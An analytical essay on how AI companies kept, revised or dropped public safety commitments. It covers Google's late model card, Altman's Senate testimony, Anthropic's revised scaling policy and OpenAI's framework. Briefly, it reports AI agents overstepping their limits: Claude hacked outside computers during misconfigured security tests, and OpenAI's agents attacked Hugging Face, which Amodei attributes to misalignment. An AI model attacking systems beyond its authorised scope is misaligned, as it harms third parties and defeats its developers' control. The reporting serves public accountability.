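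Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. The company did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model and reports its safety tests.

At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024, Google signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 9 April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* reported that critics considered the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a violation of Google's promises.

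Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it launched a preview version that was essentially the same model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, records that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

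On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of failing to honour its international commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. The signatories asked Google to define "deployment" clearly and to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports.

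A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that "we're fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers rigorously check the company's models, including Gemini 2.5.

The reply leaves out when the checks took place. Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. The institute could still find faults for Google to fix, but its findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

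PauseAI argued that Google broke the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, on assessing risks, by publishing its report so late. It said Google explicitly broke the eighth by not saying whether governments took part in the tests, even when reporters asked. The second charge is stronger. A late report doesn't show that Google skipped its tests, and a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release. But companies had agreed in Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved, and Google didn't do so in its model card.

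Other companies also published less than critics wanted. Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". But the delay was more awkward for Google DeepMind, because its case for releasing models depends so much on testing them first. For three weeks, people outside the company could use the model but had no published test results to judge that case by.

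The parliamentarians' question about deployment exposed a gap in the framework. Under version 2.0, in force that spring, a model at a critical level needed an approved safety case only before "general availability", which arguably didn't include a release labelled experimental. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed the wording to "external deployments". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defined these as releases to anyone outside Google, though small private trials may be exempt from the full assessment. A public experimental release would now clearly count. But neither revision set a deadline for publishing a model card, so the company could follow its current framework in full and still publish its next model card weeks late.

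## What did staff tell legislators?

Sam Altman defended OpenAI before US Senate committees in May 2023 and May 2025, and in 2025 he opposed something close to what he had asked for in 2023. Legislators at a hearing can interrupt a witness and read out what the witness has said elsewhere, whereas the British parliamentarians who objected to Google's late model card could only write a letter.

### Altman in May 2023

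On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Senator Chris Coons told him that the fundamental question was how OpenAI decides a model is safe enough to deploy (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman replied by explaining why OpenAI deployed models at all. He said that people and institutions needed time to understand the technology while it was "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well".

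He said less about Coons's own question. He said a model had to meet "a bar of safety", and that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it, partly to decide what the standards would be. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework, which defined danger levels in advance, seven months after the hearing.

Altman had made the same case for gradual release in his February 2023 essay, adding that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. He didn't repeat this condition to Coons, but he included a milder version in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). There he cited the essay and said OpenAI would be "increasingly cautious" about creating and deploying more capable models.

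He also wrote that OpenAI released new models "to gradually larger groups of people". OpenAI did this with DALL·E 2, but it opened ChatGPT to everyone after about 200 paid testers had tried it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, objected mainly to the scale of releases. Marcus said a company could release a model to one million or 10 million people and find the problems before it reached 100 million. He wanted outside scientists to review a safety case before any release on the larger scale. If the purpose of early release is to learn while mistakes are small, Marcus's limited release serves it at least as well as ChatGPT's launch did.

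Altman was more definite about regulation in his spoken answers than in his written statement. In the statement, he said the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above some threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, require models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and require independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman said, "We've been calling for this."

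The licences Altman proposed would not have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, so he could ask for strict licensing without offering to hold anything back. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, and that current models didn't require a new agency. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did accept some burden for OpenAI, saying that regulators should put the most pressure on it, Google and the few other leading companies, and spare start-ups and open-source projects.

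### Questions about the worst case and a pause

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and said he was optimistic about them. Marcus then said he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had never named it.

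Altman named his worst fear only after another witness pointed out that he had not done so. He said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. His answer was frank for a chief executive, but it was vaguer than the sentence Blumenthal had just read to him and did not repeat its claim about humanity's existence. Near the end he said, without prompting, that the senators should also spend time on the risks of more capable systems.

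Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on more powerful models. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The rush transcript prints this reply under Hawley's name. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and cared more about audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it didn't understand and need to stop.

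This was the closest he came to a commitment about OpenAI's own models, and he described it as a plan. It required little change, since the company was already doing what he described. His suggestion that a model should meet safety standards before a company trains it was more demanding, because release rules alone do nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the lab.

### Altman in May 2025

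Two years later Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing that its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

| | Senate, May 2023 | Senate, May 2025 | Essays and company documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release policy | Iterative deployment, with the most capable models on OpenAI's own servers | Worldwide use of American products, including an open model | Iterative deployment (February 2023 and March 2025) |
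| Most serious risk | "Significant harm to the world" | "New risk areas", and an authoritarian version of AI prevailing | A threat to humanity's existence |
| Limits on labs | Licences, compulsory tests and independent audits | Some guardrails, but no heavy-handed prior approval | A possible agreement among leading labs to limit growth in computing power |
| Commitment | No plans to train GPT-5 for six months | An open model that summer | New plans for deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifts |

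Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said that would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised him as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. That is broader than what Cruz asked, because a law could require a company to test its models without making it wait for the government's permission.

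Even on the narrow reading, Altman had changed his position. A licence that an agency can refuse, combined with tests that a model must pass before deployment, is a form of prior approval. He could reply that he had never wanted a heavy-handed version, or one for ordinary models. But he had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for the approach to AGI, and in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) he wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term. By his own earlier reasoning, the case for licences had become more urgent, but he did not mention licensing in the 2025 statement.

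Altman offered one explanation when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said no, that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works. As an example, he told another senator that OpenAI staff had an "in joke" about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU", because Europe's pre-release process left users there months behind. That delay is a real drawback, and OpenAI probably understood it better after two years of selling ChatGPT, but it is a separate issue from the dangerous capabilities that Altman had wanted an agency to test for.

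*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, published on thezvi, quotes a simpler guess, that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The 2025 hearing gives this some support, because his tone varied with the senator. He used the word "disastrous" when answering Cruz, and a few minutes later he agreed with Schatz, a Democrat, that companies should not regulate themselves. He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense. These answers are compatible, but someone who read only one of them would misunderstand his position.

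Altman also disagreed with the other industry witnesses. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards institute, to help develop AI standards. The three other witnesses, from Microsoft and two computing companies, said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

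### From safety to competition with China

The transcripts confirm that the emphasis shifted from licensing to competition with China, though China was not a new subject. When Senator Peter Welch asked in 2023 what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first named the danger of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He had also called American leadership critical in his opening remarks. At that hearing he treated competition as a reason to design regulation carefully. The 2025 hearing was about competition itself, and in his written statement Altman mainly asked Congress to help an American-led AI prevail over an authoritarian one, and gave safety one short paragraph.

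Altman's account of why OpenAI releases models changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 he wrote that learning from real use was "vital for creating safer AI systems". In 2025 he told Senator Eric Schmitt that when people use a product every day for their hardest tasks, the company learns how to improve it, and that competitors with good chips and good models can't easily catch up. Both reasons may apply to the same launch, but Altman left iterative deployment out of his written statement to the committee, even though OpenAI had published its safety case for the policy only two months earlier.

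The change also affected how OpenAI would release a model. In 2023 Altman defended keeping the most capable models on OpenAI's servers, because the company could then monitor users and act against misuse, which it could not do with an open model. In 2025 he told Senator Ted Budd that OpenAI would release a leading open-source model that summer, because "we want people to build on the US stack", meaning American chips, models and applications. The two policies are compatible, since OpenAI could still keep its best models closed, but competition had become a sufficient reason to give up a safeguard that Altman had recommended to the Senate.

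Altman still defended testing. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked him about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, he said that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. He described much the same practice as in 2023, but no longer asked Congress to make it compulsory.

### Amodei and Clark

Dario Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, ten weeks after Altman. He warned that within two or three years AI systems might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He asked for a rule requiring new models to pass rigorous safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before any public release. He also asked for more funding for the science of testing and for the country to secure its supply of advanced chips. The testing rule was stricter than Anthropic's case for a race to the top required, because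 that case relies at first on rivals choosing to copy a careful lab.

Jack Clark's two appearances before House committees show how much a committee's choice of subject affects testimony. In June 2019, while OpenAI was partway through releasing GPT-2, he spoke as its policy director at an Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos and recordings. In June 2025, as a co-founder of Anthropic, he appeared before the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and argued for tighter controls on chip exports. He talked more about China the second time, which the committee's subject made almost unavoidable.

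### Two former insiders

In September 2024 the same Senate subcommittee heard from two people who had left OpenAI. William Saunders, a researcher there for three years, said the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He also described long periods when security weaknesses would have let hundreds of engineers steal its most advanced models. Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, asked for transparency rules, outside audits and protection for employees who report dangers.

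Their requests were close to Altman's in 2023, when he asked for independent audits and compulsory tests. The dispute was over what OpenAI did in the meantime. Altman had told the subcommittee that the company tested extensively before each release, and in 2025 he said he was "very proud of our safety record on the whole", though it was not perfect. Saunders could know how staff did some of that work, but as one researcher he could not speak for every team. His charge about security is more specific than Altman's reply, but outsiders could have checked it only if OpenAI had let an auditor in. That is a good argument for the audits, which both men had supported at some point.

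### Anthropic's letter and its draft bill

Anthropic's dealings with Congress drew criticism in 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of the company's actions that he thought conflicted with its reputation, and thezvi reproduced it along with Amodei's long reply.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders during security tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back.

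A misconfigured test explains how Claude could reach real computers, but it may not fully explain why Claude attacked them. If Claude believed the outside systems were part of the exercise, the mistake was mostly Anthropic's. If Claude had signs that they were real and continued anyway, the setup is only part of the explanation, and the rest is the kind of behaviour that safety researchers worry about. The wording of the letter to legislators favoured the first explanation, which is more reassuring.

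Amodei was less reassuring in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blamed misalignment for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and wrote that "similar, though less severe" incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, but legislators who had read only the letter would have had little reason to agree.

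Calvin also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that later leaked. He said it would have overridden significant parts of state law, apparently including states' ability to block dangerous deployments, and set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. He acknowledged that the draft had good provisions. thezvi called it a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

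This fits awkwardly with Amodei's public position. In his reply to Calvin, he pointed out that his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had argued that the government should have the power to block model releases, and that people had attacked Anthropic intensely for it. He also said that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53, the Californian law, and had wanted a stronger version. The draft didn't contradict the essay outright, because it would have left the federal government some power to block a release. But officials could almost never have used that power, so it would have offered much less protection than readers of the essay might have expected, especially if the states lost their own powers.

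Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. In thezvi's summary, he agreed Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but seemed to think the correct rate of error is not zero. He asked readers to weigh these mistakes against decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from the general public until June so that selected partners could strengthen their defences first. To catch dangerous biology questions, it also blocks so many harmless ones that competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

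thezvi accepted that those decisions had been costly. They bear less directly on Calvin's complaint about Congress, because a company can be careful with its own models and still propose a weak law. thezvi judged the draft by its provisions and did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced.

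## How did staff explain dropping the commitment to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its staff defended the change in public but gave different explanations. Some admitted the original promise had been a mistake, and some said circumstances had changed since 2023. Others said Anthropic had never promised as much as people believed.

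### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Staff designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning before the security for the next level was ready, staff would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, they could not resume until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security in place. If a model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down its weights immediately and executives would consider deleting them.

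Anthropic allowed itself a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The company might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. It expected most other changes to be "incremental".

Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". So in 2023 the company had already decided that a rival's recklessness would not excuse its own, except in an emergency.

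### From version 2.0 to version 3.0

Anthropic first relaxed this position in October 2024. It wrote in version 2.0 that it "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. GovAI calls this an escape clause and notes that Anthropic put it in a footnote.

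In the same version, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, and later that month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Critics were already complaining by then, and a forum post from around the launch was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

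| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| If a rival is less careful | No change, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if the rival passes a threshold first | No promise to hold back |
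| Strongest future safeguards | A company commitment, to be defined later | A company commitment, only partly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Regular public reporting | Evaluation results, where possible | Key information on evaluations and deployment | Risk Reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but stopped promising to add stronger ones on its own. For instance, it now recommends, but no longer promises, security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. It added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it does not treat as hard commitments, and it grades its own progress toward them.

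An appendix still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them.

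Anthropic promises to wait if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful, but not in the harder case, where several labs are closely matched and some of them are careless. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, as any company is.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's official reason for the change was a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from acting together but one company acting alone might achieve little or even do harm. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept the same argument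 in version 3.1.

The argument is fairly convincing about misuse. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a terrorist can use that one, so a pause at Anthropic protects few people.

This argument is weaker for loss of control, because each lab's models are then a separate source of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9%, and it falls to about 4% if one lab pauses. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two labs to about 3% or more. Anthropic's research and example might reduce its rivals' risk by that much, but the policy contains no estimate of the effect.

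In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

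Anthropic also blamed governments' turn toward competitiveness and growth. It feared that one company alone could not meet the policy's requirements at higher levels, and cited a report by the research institute RAND that calls the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

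This explanation relies mainly on changed circumstances, and what it says about politics is largely true. Anthropic wrote its first policy shortly before the Bletchley summit, when strict regulation looked much more likely than it did in early 2026. But the political change was not complete. A commenter pointed out that the European Union's code of practice tells companies to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

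Competition explains less, because Anthropic already had OpenAI and Google as rivals when it wrote the 2023 footnote.

### Kaplan's remarks to TIME

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board had approved the new policy unanimously.

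Kaplan's account differed from the official one on how much risk Anthropic adds. He said that if others went ahead anyway, Anthropic would not be "actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's policy itself is more careful. In it, the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add relatively little to the total. A lab that builds one of the most capable models in the world adds some risk, if only because the model could be stolen or misbehave.

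Kaplan also denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". This is hard to reconcile with the policy's text. In 2023 Anthropic refused to let rivals' models lower its standards, but in 2026 it cited rivals' behaviour as the reason it could no longer promise to meet those standards alone. His denial makes more sense if he meant the company's purpose, which had always been to do safety work at or near the frontier. A long pause would have threatened that purpose, but this was just as true when Anthropic promised to pause.

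### Karnofsky on bad incentives

Holden Karnofsky gave the longest defence, in a personal post on the day of the release. In 2023 he helped METR, the testing group previously called ARC Evals, develop the basic idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he had a personal stake in the company.

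Karnofsky argued that a rigid promise can distort the judgments that are supposed to trigger it. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop for years, its staff would be under pressure to find that it hadn't. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the model weights against state-backed thieves in that time without pausing, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause, and he didn't think Anthropic should do either.

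Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well when its targets were hard but achievable. His main example was resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden help from a model, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into its products, run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Many busy departments had to cooperate, and he believed they would not have done so without something like the RSP. He was less sure that the result had been worth the effort.

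Some public evidence supports his claim about incentives. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case showing how it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. In version 3.0 it replaced this threshold with a higher one.

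Critics can interpret the same events as Anthropic changing its threshold just as its models reached it. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and in 2025 it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary. It could adopt those safeguards without too great a sacrifice. As Karnofsky's argument implies, a company's temptation to deny that a model has crossed a threshold probably depends on what it would have to give up by admitting it.

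Version 3.0 does not remove that temptation entirely. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk its rivals create, and its staff will sometimes want that to be true. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument, which offers some protection.

Karnofsky also answered people who thought a lone pause would alert the world to the danger. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, such a pause would make Anthropic look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doubted he could specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

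### Was a pause ever a goal?

Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies. He said he had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. As evidence, he cited METR's 2023 introduction to such policies. METR had suggested that a company might let itself continue scaling if reckless competitors were rushing ahead, provided it openly admitted that this was no longer safe.

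This is good evidence of what Karnofsky and METR intended, but Anthropic left METR's exception out of version 1.0 and included only the narrower one for an extreme emergency. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", and printed the pause commitment in bold.

Anthropic described the commitment in the same terms in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies. The company said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

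A company can promise to pause without making the pause a goal. In the same statement, Anthropic explained that the prospect of having to pause would push it to solve safety problems so that it could continue scaling. The pause was a penalty for falling behind, which the company would hope to avoid, but it could motivate staff only if they expected the company to go through with it. Karnofsky's account of the goals may well be accurate, but it does not show that readers misunderstood the promise. He partly conceded this, writing that he wished the original RSP had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

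### What staff had told other people

The strongest objections came from people who said Anthropic staff had personally told them the promise was firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety and rationality, said employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". When he questioned them about the earlier belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, he said, they disputed that the company had ever promised this and offered the RSP as the explicit commitment he could hold it to. He said some told him they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

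Ruben Bloom wrote that employees justified working at Anthropic in 2022 by saying it would not push the frontier, and later by pointing to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). "That too has caved," he wrote.

These are recollections of private conversations, but the written record partly supports them. In an online discussion of the original policy, a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage in bold, and called such criticisms "exceedingly lazy takes". According to thezvi, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause.

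After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger replied that people were misreading his old comment. He said he had claimed only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, and that people should expect less from them now that regulation seemed extremely unlikely.

Hubinger's reading of his own comment is literally correct. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought critics had taken it out of context. But Hubinger's distinction would not have reassured the person he was answering. Someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and Hubinger's answer left out the most important condition, which is that it held only until the company rewrote the policy.

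thezvi argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He thought this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. He did not want Anthropic to keep a bad promise for its own sake, and he praised it for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. Habryka took a similar view. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made it.

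Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. It was reasonable to want specifics, though they are hard to provide when the promises were spoken. He also rejected the complaint that outsiders had expected only small adjustments. In his experience, new projects often change almost beyond recognition, and he would have predicted the same for the RSP. But Anthropic had told readers in 2023 to expect mostly incremental updates, so outsiders had more reason to expect small changes than he acknowledged.

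Thomas gave the frankest reply to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought staff had used those commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict rules.

Thomas said there had been no single moment of decision. He agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disagreed about regulation, saying that Anthropic had hoped to show that such commitments worked so that governments could require them. He accepted that in 2023 and 2024 many employees had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. He wrote that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including on his own part.

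Thomas also said that in January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Yet Anthropic still called the RSP a public commitment in version 2.1, which it published in March 2025, and it kept that wording in May.

For about a year, outsiders were reading a firm promise that influential people inside Anthropic wanted to replace. The new policy was still a proposal until the board approved it, which thezvi reports happened only "very recently", but Anthropic could have warned outsiders that the promise was under review without announcing an outcome.

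### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise openly and replace it with something else.

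They saw real gains in the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. They also welcomed a new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it works better and costs about the same.

But they also thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report will not. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They noted that Anthropic would mostly assess its own work, because the policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above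 a certain capability.

They were less troubled than many by Anthropic dropping the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause and partly because the escape clause had already made the promise conditional. The second reason applies only from October 2024, after the policy's first year. Even then, the clause applied only if another developer had passed a threshold first or was about to. thezvi points out that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross one.

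Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. One commenter on Karnofsky's post went further, saying that Amodei had helped create the lack of political will by repeatedly dismissing a pause in his essays. This is a fair challenge to the appeal to circumstances, because a leading AI company can influence the politics it describes. It is unclear how much difference Amodei could have made, and later in 2026 he began to call for pacing.

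### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception ten months earlier, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

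The clause resembles Anthropic's from October 2024, but Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, while OpenAI could act only after a release. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions apply. OpenAI could also meet its last condition by being more careful than a reckless competitor, and still not be careful enough.

OpenAI explained the clause only in a post under the company's name. It described the clause as a way to respond to changes in the field, and said the wider update would bring a sharper focus and stronger requirements. OpenAI did not say that its earlier framework had been a mistake or that people had misunderstood it. It cited circumstances that might arise later and said what it might do about them. Someone who relied on the framework after April 2025 at least knew about the exception, whereas readers of Anthropic's first policy had been told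 that rivals' models would not count.

### What follows from each explanation

Admitting an error, citing changed circumstances and reinterpreting the promise have different consequences for whatever a company promises next.

If the promise failed because circumstances changed, Anthropic should be willing to restore it when they improve. The appendix to version 3.0 partly reflects this, since the company would hold back if its competitors were careful too. Sam Bowman of Anthropic cited changed circumstances and also admitted an error when he wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". He admitted to a bad forecast but did not say that promising to pause had been wrong at the time.

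Karnofsky argues that rigid promises create incentives that distort a company's judgment about its own models. If he is right, Anthropic should not restore the commitment to pause even in a better political climate. His explanation fits the evidence fairly well, and outsiders can test it by checking whether Risk Reports become more candid now that a bad finding no longer triggers a pause.

The claim that Anthropic never really promised a unilateral pause has the least support in the company's documents. It also does the most to undermine later promises, because if readers misread such plain wording in 2023, they have no reason to trust their reading of the current policy.

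Staff and critics soon argued over the word "committed". When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" under version 3.0 to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected and suggested "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but thezvi rejected that too. Thomas's phrase is accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for the earlier promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped by changing the policy.

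## Why did staff who had argued against a pause later argue for slowing down?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". A month later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. But in September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

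In September he still opposed a pause, as he had in January, but he had changed his position on slowing down. He now hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which would be a substantial slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, about AI's growing part in AI research |
| July | Lab employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks |
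| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist publishes "An Alien Mind" |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first pacing essay, and Altman agrees with it |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes "Managing frontier AI risk" |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second pacing essay, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

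### The employees' letter

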